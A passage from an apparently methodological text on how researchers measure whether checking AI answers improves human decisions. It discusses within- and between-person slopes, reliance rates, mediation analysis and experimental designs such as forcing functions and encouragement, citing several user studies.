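Splitting the slope into $\beta_B$ and $\beta_W$ separates the confounders but does not remove them. Trust and skill can still distort $\beta_B$, and suspicion of particular answers can still distort $\beta_W$. A real effect on single trials also may not produce a visible difference between people. In the last example, the effect was real for every person, but the people who checked more still did worse. *Experiments in Daily Life* (Neubauer, Koval and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for psychological experiments in general.

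### Who checks, and on which questions

Yazan and colleagues estimated both slopes from their 199 participants. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions. The researchers randomised which three, unlike in the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, so about half the participants saw a wrong answer to any given question.

Participants could send the chatbot more messages, search the web or consult another AI system. Yazan and colleagues counted visits to AI sources, which included other chatbots and AI-written search summaries, separately from visits to other websites.

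Whether people visited websites depended largely on the person. Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 never visited one, and 54 visited one for only some of the questions. Only the data from those 54 can show whether a person does better on questions where they visit a website than on questions where they don't, although the 82 did vary in how many pages they opened. In a model of who visited a website for which question, the variance between people was 28.5 on the log-odds scale and the variance between questions was zero. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a website.

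Suspicion may still have played a part. When Yazan and colleagues asked how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, and only 33 said they always check. Most mentioned intuition, such as an answer sounding wrong. Some people may have visited a website for every question but looked harder when they had doubts.

The web search button and the tracking extension may also have made checking more habitual than usual. Participants' average familiarity with the topics was about 2 out of 7, so they knew little that could make a particular answer look suspicious.

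People were more likely to visit the web when they thought a question was harder for the chatbot (odds ratio 1.5 per standard deviation). Whether the chatbot was right made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.02), although the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7. The researchers randomised which answers were wrong, so the content of the questions can't explain this result.

However, the model may leave out part of the effect of a wrong answer because it also adjusts for perceived difficulty. If a wrong answer made people think the question was hard for the chatbot, and this made them search, the adjustment would remove this part of the effect from the estimate. A simple comparison of search rates for right and wrong answers would include it.

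The next table shows how several predictors were related to choosing the right answer. Positive numbers mean higher odds of being right for each standard deviation increase in the predictor, and asterisks mark results with p below 0.05.

| Predictor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.54* | −0.37* | 0.06 |
| Perceived difficulty for the chatbot | −1.55* | 0.91* | −0.17* |
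| Familiarity with the topic | 0.35* | −0.45* | −0.09 |
| Visits to AI sources | 0.53* | 0.11 | 0.20* |
| Visits to other websites | −0.14 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more inclined to reject its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Their odds of being right were about 79% lower when the chatbot was right and about 2.5 times as high when it was wrong. People who trusted the chatbot more showed the opposite pattern. Both associations nearly disappear when the analysis combines the chatbot's right and wrong answers, because the opposing effects cancel out.

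The associations for visits to non-AI websites had the same signs as those for perceived difficulty, but they were small and could easily be due to chance. If websites had often settled the question, people who visited them should have done better in both columns. They may have found little, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. People may also have visited more pages when they were struggling, which would hide a benefit.

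### Trust that people report afterwards

The roles of trust and perceived difficulty are hard to interpret from these numbers because participants reported both after choosing their answers. Someone who had just found a website that contradicted the chatbot had good reason to rate the question as hard for it. The difficulty rating may therefore be a result of searching and rejecting the chatbot's answer, rather than a cause.

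Participants reported their trust after all six questions. Yazan and colleagues treat it as a general attitude that people brought to the study, and the questionnaire did ask about chatbots in general. But people who checked had more chances to catch the chatbot's three wrong answers, which could have lowered their trust. One participant explained their distrust by saying the chatbots were "mostly wrong". Low trust may therefore be partly a result of checking, as well as a reason for it.

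Pitts and colleagues measured trust before and after their programming task. Following the chatbot's wrong suggestions was correlated with trust in the chatbot after the task (r = 0.44), but not significantly with general trust in AI before it. These results fit the idea that students' trust resulted from how they had used the chatbot, since a student who accepts a wrong suggestion without noticing has no reason to trust the chatbot less. However, the two questionnaires also differed in content, and with only 50 students, a modest correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

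Researchers who want to adjust for trust should therefore measure it before the first trial. Adjusting for trust measured at the end may remove part of the effect of checking, just as adjusting for a late suspicion rating does on single trials.

### Should people consult another AI?

Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more AI sources were more accurate, and they recommend verifying a chatbot's answers with other AI tools. The difference between the two slopes in their own data weakens this advice.

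| Source | Single slope | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the study's chatbot | 0.20 (p = 0.006) | 0.13 (p = 0.082) | 0.15 (p = 0.037) |
| Visits to AI sources | 0.20 (p = 0.008) | 0.29 (p < 0.001) | 0.00 (p = 0.978) |
| Visits to other websites | −0.03 (p = 0.663) | 0.00 (p = 0.969) | −0.03 (p = 0.683) |

People who visited more AI sources on average were more likely to be right, with odds about 34% higher per standard deviation. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they visited more AI sources than usual. If the second AI had supplied the right answers, accuracy should have been higher on those questions. People who tend to open a second AI may instead be better at this kind of task. The model adjusts for trust and familiarity with terms such as "token" and "prompt", but not for general knowledge, search skill or effort.

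The association was also clear only when the study's chatbot was right. When it was wrong, and people most needed a second opinion, visits to AI sources had a small and uncertain association with accuracy (0.11, p = 0.329). A second AI may often have repeated the mistake, because the researchers had picked questions that both chatbots and AI-written search summaries tend to get wrong. For the question about animals that recognise themselves in mirrors, for example, some summaries name magpies.

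A second AI could still be useful despite the zero slope. The slope's 95% interval runs from odds about 13% lower to about 15% higher per standard deviation. People may have opened more AI sources on questions they personally found hard, which would hide a benefit. The 59% of participants who never visited an AI source add nothing to the within-person estimate. The first visit may help more than the fifth, in which case a count of pages is a poor measure. The advice could be right, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different people, who chose for themselves whether to use a second AI.

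The same person tended to be more accurate when they sent more messages to the study's own chatbot (a within-person association of 0.15). This is slightly better evidence that the messages helped, because stable differences between people can't explain it. However, the analysis combined right and wrong chatbot answers, so it can't show whether people became better at telling them apart.

### One RAIR and one RSR for each person

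Yazan and colleagues had no first answers, so they could compare people only on accuracy and agreement with the chatbot. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, calculated RAIR and RSR for 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist judged 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, and could revise each judgement after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was wrong on five images. The study can't show how checking affects RAIR and RSR, because the dermatologists had nothing to look up, but it does show how trust affects them.

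Across all the dermatologists, RAIR was 10.0% (139 of 1,384 trials) and RSR was 85.6% (487 of 569). They mostly kept their first judgement. Those who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. More experienced dermatologists reported less trust and, through that lower trust, had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR.

Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in RAIR and 21% of the variance in RSR, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The published percentages match the sizes of the correlations (0.24 and 0.21) before squaring. The dermatologists also rated their trust after the task, so trust may have made them follow the AI, or following it may have made them report more trust.

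These correlations rest on very few trials per person. On average, a dermatologist had 6.2 trials that counted towards RAIR and 2.6 that counted towards RSR. Someone with two RSR trials can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. A few dermatologists probably had no RSR score, because their first judgement was wrong on all five images where the AI was wrong.

Even eight trials give a rough measure. If a person's true RSR is 0.5, the standard error of their measured RSR is

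$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}}\approx0.18$$

About 29% of such people would score 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, by luck alone. A researcher comparing two of them might think that one gives in to the AI and the other resists it, even though both behave the same way.

This noise weakens correlations. Suppose people's true RSRs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With eight trials each, only 44% of the variance in measured RSR reflects real differences between people. The noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of this share, so a true correlation of 0.40 between checking and RSR would show up as about 0.27. A researcher would need about 109 people instead of 47 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 40 qualifying trials per person, the correlation would be about 0.36. Errors in measuring how much each person checks would weaken it further.

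A trial-level model with person effects uses the same data better than a simple correlation between people's checking rates and their RSRs. The correlation gives someone with one qualifying trial as much weight as someone with eight. If the first person kept their answer on their only trial and the second on six of eight, their RSRs are 1 and 0.75, and the first looks like the better judge. Because a single success is weak evidence, the model estimates the first person's ability as close to the average for people who check as much as they do. It also separates real variation between people from variation due to chance.

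The model can also allow for differences in people's qualifying trials. A skilled dermatologist's first judgement is usually wrong only on difficult images, so their RAIR depends mostly on those, while a beginner's RAIR also includes easier ones. The beginner could therefore look more willing to accept good advice only because the advice was easier to recognise as good. The item effects $v_i$ account for this to the extent that the same images are difficult for everyone.

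## What mediation analysis can and cannot show

Comparing trials and comparing people both leave confounders in place, because people choose which answers to check. Researchers can instead randomise something that changes how much people check, such as the interface. Suppose half the participants in a study get a new interface with a search button beside each AI answer. They check more than the other half, and in both halves people keep more right answers on the trials they check. These results suggest but do not show that the new interface protects people from wrong advice by making them check. Mediation analysis estimates the size of this possible effect.

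### The path equations

The usual method, which Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, place within a broader framework, fits two linear equations:

$$M=\alpha_M+aT+\varepsilon_M$$
$$Y=\alpha_Y+c'T+bM+\varepsilon_Y$$

For a study of RSR, $T$ is 1 if the person has the new interface, $M$ is 1 if they check the answer, and $Y$ is 1 if they keep their right answer on a wrong-advice trial. The coefficient $a$ is the effect of the interface on checking. The coefficient $b$ is the difference in RSR between checked and unchecked trials with the same interface. Their product, $ab$, is the estimated indirect effect, the part of the interface's effect that supposedly runs through checking. The direct effect, $c'$, is the rest of the interface's effect, so the total effect is $ab+c'$.

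The researchers randomised the interface, so they can trust the estimates of $a$ and of the total effect. They did not randomise the checks, so $b$ is a correlation, as it would be in an observational study. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) write in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* that adding a mediator that researchers only measured "breaks" the experimental design.

Mediation analysis can go wrong in the earlier example of the useless check. With the ordinary interface, people check the AI's answer in 56% of the trials where it is wrong. Suppose the new interface raises this to 76%, because people now check about 94% of the answers they doubt and 49% of those they don't. Checking still changes no decisions.

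| Wrong-advice trials | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Share checked | 56% | 76% |
| RSR on checked trials | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| RSR on unchecked trials | 33.6% | 27.8% |
| RSR on all trials | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Here $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.292, so the estimated gain in RSR from checking is 0.20 × 0.292 = 0.058, or 5.8 points, but the true gain is zero. With 1,000 independent trials for each interface, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.3 to 7.3 points, so the estimate would look very reliable. If the interface also raised checking by 20 points on right-advice trials, where the naive slope is −0.267, checking would appear to lower RAIR by 5.3 points.

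The total effect on RSR is zero, so the analysis also gives a direct effect of −5.8 points, which is the difference between the interfaces in both the checked and unchecked rows of the table. Many of the extra checks are of answers people did not doubt, which lowers RSR on checked trials. The remaining unchecked trials include even fewer doubted answers than before, so RSR falls there too.

A total effect of zero does not necessarily reveal the mistake, because direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs and cancel. Imai, Keele and Tingley point this out, and add that a programme could then be improved by giving the helpful mediator a larger role. A researcher who followed this advice here would redesign the interface to encourage more checks, even though the checks are useless.

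### Sequential ignorability

To say when $ab$ has a causal meaning, Imai, Keele and Tingley define the indirect effect by what the same person would do in different circumstances. Let $M_i(1)$ be whether person $i$ would check with the new interface, and $M_i(0)$ whether they would check with the ordinary one. Let $Y_i(t,m)$ be their decision with interface $t$ if their checking were $m$. The indirect effect is

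$$\delta_i(t)=Y_i(t,M_i(1))-Y_i(t,M_i(0))$$

For someone who would check with the new interface but not with the ordinary one, $\delta_i(1)$ compares two decisions made with the new interface, one after a check and one without. Researchers can never observe the decision without a check, because this person checks when using the new interface.

They therefore need an assumption, which Imai, Keele and Tingley call sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

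$$\{Y_i(t',m),M_i(t)\}\perp T_i\mid X_i=x$$
$$Y_i(t',m)\perp M_i(t)\mid T_i=t,\;X_i=x$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $X_i$ stands for characteristics that researchers measured before assigning the interface. The first line requires that the interface a person gets is unrelated to how they would check and decide, which randomisation guarantees. The second requires that, among people with the same interface and measured characteristics, checking is as good as random. Each of these people must also have some chance of checking and some chance of not checking.

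Suspicion violates the second line of the assumption. In the example, each person would make the same decision with or without a check. Yet with the ordinary interface, people would keep their correct answer on 62.9% of the trials they check and 33.6% of the others. The assumption requires these shares to be equal, and adjusting for general trust in chatbots would not equalize them.

The data can't show whether the second line holds. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) works out how much an experiment that randomises only the treatment can reveal without assuming that it does. When the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range of possible average indirect effects always includes zero. So even with unlimited trials, such an experiment could not show whether checking had helped or harmed people.

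### How strong would the confounding have to be?

Researchers can still ask how badly the assumption would have to fail to change their conclusion. In the path equations, $\varepsilon_M$ is the part of checking that the interface doesn't explain, and $\varepsilon_Y$ is the part of the decision that the interface and checking don't explain. If suspicion affects both checking and the decision, these two terms will be correlated. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers recalculate the indirect effect for different values of this correlation, $\rho$, to find the value at which the effect disappears.

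Imai, Keele and Tingley demonstrate the method on an experiment in which 1,801 unemployed workers either attended job-search workshops or received a booklet. The standard analysis suggested that the workshops slightly reduced depression by making people more confident about finding work, with an indirect effect of −0.016 on a five-point scale. In a version that allowed this effect to differ between the groups, the effect fell to zero at a $\rho$ of −0.165 with the workshops and −0.245 without them. The corresponding value in another study was 0.48, so a weaker confounder could overturn the workshop result.

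For the useless check with the ordinary interface, the indirect effect falls to zero when $\rho$ is about 0.29. This is also the true value of $\rho$, since suspicion correlates at 0.59 with checking and at 0.49 with keeping one's answer, and 0.59 × 0.49 = 0.29. A researcher who had not measured suspicion would learn only that a confounder this strong could explain the whole effect.

Squaring the two correlations makes it easier to judge whether such a confounder is plausible. Suspicion would need to account for about 35% of the variance in checking and 24% of the variance in decisions, or some other pair of shares with the same product. Researchers could collect suspicion ratings in a separate pilot study to see whether shares this large are realistic. There is no fixed value of $\rho$ above which a result is safe.

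### When the interface changes suspicion

So far the interface has affected how much people check but not how much they doubt the AI. Real interfaces often affect both. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish cues that make verification easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative or complete. A list of sources could do both. They also conclude that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

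Suppose a warning raises the share of wrong-advice trials with high suspicion from 60% to 80%. People still check 80% of the answers they doubt and 20% of the others, and the checks still have no effect. Checking rises from 56% to 68%, and RSR rises from 50% to 60%. This time the interface does improve RSR, but only by making people more suspicious. The mediation analysis gives an $a$ of 0.12 and a $b$ of 0.26, and so wrongly attributes 3.1 of the 10 points to checking.

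Suspicion is now a confounder that the treatment affects, so even measuring it perfectly doesn't generally solve the problem. To isolate the effect of checking, a researcher would need to know how someone would decide if they had seen the warning but checked only as much as they would have without it. That decision depends on their suspicion with the warning, but the amount of checking depends on their suspicion without it. The researcher can't observe the same person under both conditions on the same trial, and so needs a further assumption about how the two levels of suspicion are related.

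Comparing people with the same suspicion rating can also introduce bias. Many people who find nothing suspicious without a warning would have noticed a problem if warned, whereas those who find nothing suspicious even after a warning may know less about the subject. So if a researcher compares the two interfaces only on trials with low suspicion, the groups may differ in knowledge, even though randomisation had made them alike.

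### Timing and dropped participants

People may doubt the AI's advice, or privately decide to reject it, before they check it, so recording the check before the final answer does not make checking as good as randomly assigned.

Measuring suspicion earlier helps more, but only if the rating comes before the randomised part of the interface. Researchers could show everyone the same AI answer, ask for a suspicion rating, and then randomise whether a search button appears, so that the button can't influence the rating. This order is impossible when the treatment is a warning or a confidence score displayed with the answer, because people can't doubt a particular answer before they have seen it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between the bias from asking after treatment and the risk that asking first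 changes how people respond.

Researchers sometimes drop participants who didn't use the new feature, reasoning that it can't have helped them. In the example with the useless check, dropping unchecked trials from only the new interface's group is alone enough to make that interface appear to raise RSR by 7.0 points (57.0% against 50.0% under the ordinary interface). Dropping unchecked trials from both groups is alone enough to make it appear to lower RSR by 5.8 points (57.0% against 62.9%).

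Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had dropped cases or adjusted for variables in ways that risked post-treatment bias. Six of the studies used a mediation technique.

They also ran an experiment to show how large the bias can be. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge, Allison Eid, and a randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When they adjusted for how far people thought Eid's ideology was from their own, the effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among people who saw her as close to their own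 views and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

The endorsement had made people see Eid as more conservative. Those who felt close to her after reading about it were therefore more conservative themselves than those who felt close to her without reading about it. The subgroups were no longer comparable, although a researcher could easily have claimed that ideology mediated the effect.

Montgomery and colleagues recommend comparing all participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took up the treatment. In the checking example, this gives the correct total effect of zero. However, it does not show how an interface works when the total effect isn't zero.

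### Randomising the checks as well

If nobody has randomised the checks, researchers could do so. They might show in one experiment that an interface increases checking, and in another that checking improves decisions. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) describe experiments on mediators as a step in the right direction, but warn that such experiments can't overcome some threats to inference.

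When people respond differently, multiplying average effects can give an indirect effect with the wrong sign. Suppose the new interface raises checking by 60 percentage points for half of the participants, but they judge websites poorly, so a check lowers their chance of keeping a right answer by 10 points. For the other half, a check raises that chance by 50 points, but the interface looks so authoritative that they check 20 points less. On average, the interface raises checking by 20 points and a check raises RSR by 20 points, so multiplying the averages gives an indirect gain of 4 points. The true indirect effect is a loss of 6 points in the first half and 10 points in the second, or 8 points on average. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto make the same objection to combining two separate experiments in this way.

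An alternative is a parallel design, in which researchers randomly split the participants between two experiments. In one, they randomise only the interface and let participants check as they like, which gives the total effect. In the other, they randomise both the interface and whether participants check, which gives the direct effect with checking held fixed. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect leaves the indirect effect.

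The parallel design would work well for the version of the example where a check reveals the truth half the time. There, the new interface would raise RSR from 60.4% to 66.3% solely by raising checking from 56% to 76%. The standard mediation analysis would overstate the indirect effect at 9.8 points and report a direct effect of −3.9 points. In the parallel design, the second experiment would show no direct effect, so researchers would correctly attribute the whole 5.9-point gain to checking.

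The subtraction depends on two further assumptions. First, people must make the same decision after a check they chose to do as after one the researchers required. Someone who has to open a source may only skim it, or may take the instruction as a hint that the AI is wrong. Second, a check must have the same effect on a given person with either interface, which would be false if the new interface led people to better sources. Researchers can test whether the average effects are equal, but they could be equal even if individual effects differ, because increases for some people could offset decreases for others.

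An experiment on fairness shows how this second assumption can fail. Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to change activity in a brain region while people decided whether to accept fair or unfair offers of money. According to Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, the stimulation had less effect when offers were fair, so the effect of the mediator (brain activity) depended on the treatment (the fairness of the offer). Without the assumption, a parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect, although that range sometimes excludes zero.

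In their crossover design, each person takes part twice. Someone might first answer with the new interface and choose to check. The researchers would then give them the ordinary interface and make them check again, so that only the interface changed. Because the same person makes both decisions, the design doesn't need to assume that a check has the same effect with both interfaces. It does assume that the first round doesn't affect the second, which is unrealistic if people see the same question twice and remember what they found. If the second question is different, they may have different doubts. Versions of both designs that encourage people to check, instead of forcing them, demand less of participants, but the results apply only to people whom the encouragement influences.

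### Does a lack of engagement explain over-reliance?

Studies that formally test checking effort as a mediator of RAIR or RSR are hard to find. Researchers more often use engagement to explain an effect after they have found it. *Engaging with AI* (2025), for example, compares people's reliance before and after adding various kinds of decision support. It suggests that reflective questions make people think more critically about the AI's advice but may also lead to overthinking and under-reliance. Greater engagement could explain either better or worse decisions, so a change in reliance is poor evidence that engagement caused the change. People had also had more practice by the later phase, which could itself have affected their reliance.

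Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists comes closer to a mediation test, with trust as the mediator between experience and reliance. But they could not randomise experience or trust, and the dermatologists reported their trust after the task. Both parts of sequential ignorability are therefore doubtful.

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) examined the common view that people over-rely on AI because they don't engage with its output. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, often with AI support, and later answered similar questions without it. Buçinca and colleagues treated improvement on the later questions as a sign of engagement, since people have to think about information to learn from it. They measured over-reliance as the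 share of wrong answers when the AI was wrong.

If engagement prevented over-reliance, as is commonly thought, people who learned more should have over-relied less. Among the 316 participants in the first experiment, the correlation between learning and over-reliance was almost zero (r = 0.008, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.12). This is weak evidence against the common view, because each person's learning score came from only six questions and the AI was wrong on only six, so noise would have pulled any correlation towards zero. Differences in skill could also have hidden a relationship.

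The second experiment randomly assigned 964 participants to six kinds of support. One group saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation on every question, while another saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer. Among people who generally don't enjoy effortful thinking, those who saw only explanations learned more but also over-relied on the AI more (p = 0.04 for both). People who do enjoy it showed no such pattern. The learning result is tentative because a comparison of all six kinds of support found no significant difference in learning for either type of person.

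Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may have engaged with the explanations and found them convincing. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but unhelpful. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that running would maximise the intensity of their exercise. A person could learn this fact about running and still choose the wrong exercises.

So support that makes people think more can also lead them to make more mistakes. But the experiment can't show that the extra thinking caused the mistakes, for the same reason that a mediation analysis can't show that extra checking prevents them. Seeing only an explanation may have made people think more, which helped them resist bad advice, but also misled them in some other way that outweighed the benefit. To find out whether the extra thinking helped or hurt, researchers would need to give people the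 same explanation and randomise how closely they examine it.

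## Experiments that change how much people check

To find out whether checking improves decisions, researchers need to change how much people check without changing what those people suspect or know. Researchers can require or block a check, make people wait, prompt them to think, make checking easier, or pay for right answers. Each method changes something besides effort, and that could account for any difference in decisions.

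### Requiring and blocking checks

The most direct method is to randomise whether people check. On some trials, they must open a source before giving a final answer, and on others the links and search box are removed. Suspicion therefore doesn't determine which answers people check, and randomisation guarantees the part of sequential ignorability that mediation analysis would otherwise have to assume.

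As in the parallel design, people who have to open a source may only skim it, or may take the instruction as a hint that the AI is wrong. The hint would raise RSR and lower RAIR even if the source contained no information. Researchers can weaken the hint by explaining beforehand that a random draw decides which answers people must check.

Blocking search also has side effects. People who doubt the advice but can't search may reject it to be safe, or accept it because they have nothing better to go on. They can also still check it in their heads. Comparing trials where search is required with trials where it is blocked therefore measures the value of looking something up, which is only one kind of checking effort.

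A useful control condition would require people to open a page of similar length that is unrelated to the question. If their decisions change as much as after opening a relevant page, the instruction or the delay probably caused the change.

### Making people wait or answer first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick decisions so that people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early and influential test of them, analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong about the ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

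Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a note about the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs. The first showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The second had them choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change it. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The table gives the results for picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

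| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI at all. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. So people probably rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The experiment supports the claim that forcing reduces over-reliance, but not that it makes people better at telling right advice from wrong.

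It also can't show that closer examination of the advice caused the fall. People who had to click to see the suggestion could skip it. If a quarter of them never clicked, and none of those happened to choose the AI's wrong answer, over-reliance would fall from 64% to 48% without anyone examining the advice more closely. Skipping can't be the whole explanation, because everyone saw the suggestion in the other two designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three. But those two designs gave people time to form their own answer or made them commit to one, and people may then have defended that answer. They rated the task about equally difficult with and without forcing (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5), so there is little sign that they felt they were working harder.

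A pause after the advice appears is a cleaner manipulation because it adds no information and does not delay the advice. *Adjust for Trust*, which measured trust after every problem, also tested pauses whose timing depended on that trust, because people with high trust accept more wrong advice. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

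The pause experiment in *Adjust for Trust* used science questions with two possible answers. Each condition had 30 people, who each answered 30 questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 71% of the time. In one condition, people whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. In another, people whose trust was below 5 saw a message for ten seconds saying the AI was thinking, then saw the advice.

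With two possible answers, the study's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance equal 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR. The pause at high trust reduced both over-reliance and the sum of the two rates, so RAIR can't have fallen by as much as RSR rose. This is better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in over-reliance alone. The "thinking" message did not help, but the two delays differed in trust level as well as timing, so the results don't show that a delay works only after the advice.

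One weakness is that the treatment can affect which trials count as high-trust. If pauses change people's decisions and so their later trust, the high-trust trials in the two conditions come from different mixes of people and experiences. Researchers could avoid this by waiting until someone's trust passes 8 and then randomising whether that trial has a pause. Even then, a pause guarantees only that people spend more time, and they may not use it to reconsider the advice.

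In another experiment in the same study, people who received an explanation of the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so that they would read the explanation. Any difference between that group and people who saw no explanation could come from the explanation, the delay or both.

### Prompting people to think or search

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing functions in AI-assisted writing, where people judge a long document instead of a single answer. Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's plan and draft for five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

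After a first look at the plan, one group answered questions about what the AI had assumed in one of the steps. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted accepting work that contained an error as over-reliance.

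Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions questions and highest with the what-if questions. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Under-reliance, which here meant rejecting work that had no error, did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the kind of prompt affects over-reliance, but weak evidence that either prompt is better than none.

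The appendix to the paper seems to contradict the main result. Its statistical model gives an adjusted accuracy of 33% for the assumptions questions, 42% for both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if questions. The main text reports the opposite order. In the model, people also do better on tasks with errors, whereas in the main text they do worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the model had accidentally counted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. The accuracies would then be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42% respectively, which matches the order in the main text. The appendix would still be inconsistent about whether the assumptions questions differed from the control group, since one test gives p = 0.002 and another p = 0.33.

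The two prompts differed in more than the kind of thinking they encouraged. The assumptions questions came with possible answers that a language model had written for each step of the plan, and one of these might have pointed people to the error. The what-if questions used the same template every time. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less patient people dropped out of the assumptions group, those who remained would have been more careful even without the questions. However, 59 people finished in the group that did both exercises, which is some evidence against this explanation because they had even more to do.

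A prompt can instead ask people to look for outside evidence. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, randomly encouraged people to search online while they judged news stories. Searching increased belief in false stories. Because the encouragement was random, people's earlier doubts can't explain the difference. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI advice, but the experiment shows that more checking can make judgements worse, depending on what people find.

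### Changing the cost of a check or the reward for being right

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. Someone who receives AI advice can solve the problem alone, verify the advice or accept it unchecked. An explanation gives them little reason to verify if doing so takes as much work as solving the problem, but more reason if the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

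In five studies, 731 people in total worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. In the fourth study, with 114 people, over-reliance fell as the payment for right answers rose. In the fifth, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

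These results make it hard to argue that people accept bad advice only because they can't avoid it. They are less informative about what verifying achieves, because each manipulation can affect more than checking. A harder maze changes how often people would be right without the AI, and therefore which trials would qualify for RSR or RAIR. People may learn more from an easier explanation with the same effort. Payment affects the whole task, so someone offered more money may ignore the AI and trace a route through the maze, which would reduce over-reliance without any checking of the advice.

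Payment may also have different effects when people can't verify the answer. In *Raising the Stakes*, where participants had only pictures to look at, higher stakes led participants to take longer to decide but also to over-rely more on the AI. In a maze, by contrast, people can find out whether a route reaches the exit by putting in more effort.

Links to sources make an AI answer easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources tended to improve people's accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Participants also wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag". Credibility alone would have made people accept more wrong answers, so the improvement on wrong answers suggests that the sources also helped them spot errors. But people can be influenced by a source without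 opening it, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from checking.

### Encouragement designs

When researchers can't or don't want to force people to check, they can randomly encourage some people to check and leave everyone free to decide. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression*, cite a medical example in which researchers randomly encouraged doctors to advise pregnant women against smoking, to study how smoking affects birth weight.

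Suppose a push raises the share of wrong-advice trials that people check from 40% to 60%, and RSR rises from 50% to 54%. Dividing the effect on the outcome by the effect on checking gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{RSR}_{\text{push}}-\mathrm{RSR}_{\text{no push}}}{C_{\text{push}}-C_{\text{no push}}}=\frac{0.54-0.50}{0.60-0.40}=0.20$$

where $C$ is the share of trials checked. To see why this works, imagine 1,000 qualifying trials with the push and 1,000 without it. People would check on 400 trials in either group and would not check on another 400. The push makes a difference only on the remaining 200. If it affects decisions only by making people check, the 40 extra right answers must all come from those 200 trials. A check therefore raised the chance of keeping a right answer by 40/200, or 20 percentage points, on the trials where the push led people to check.

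The calculation depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning for checking | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
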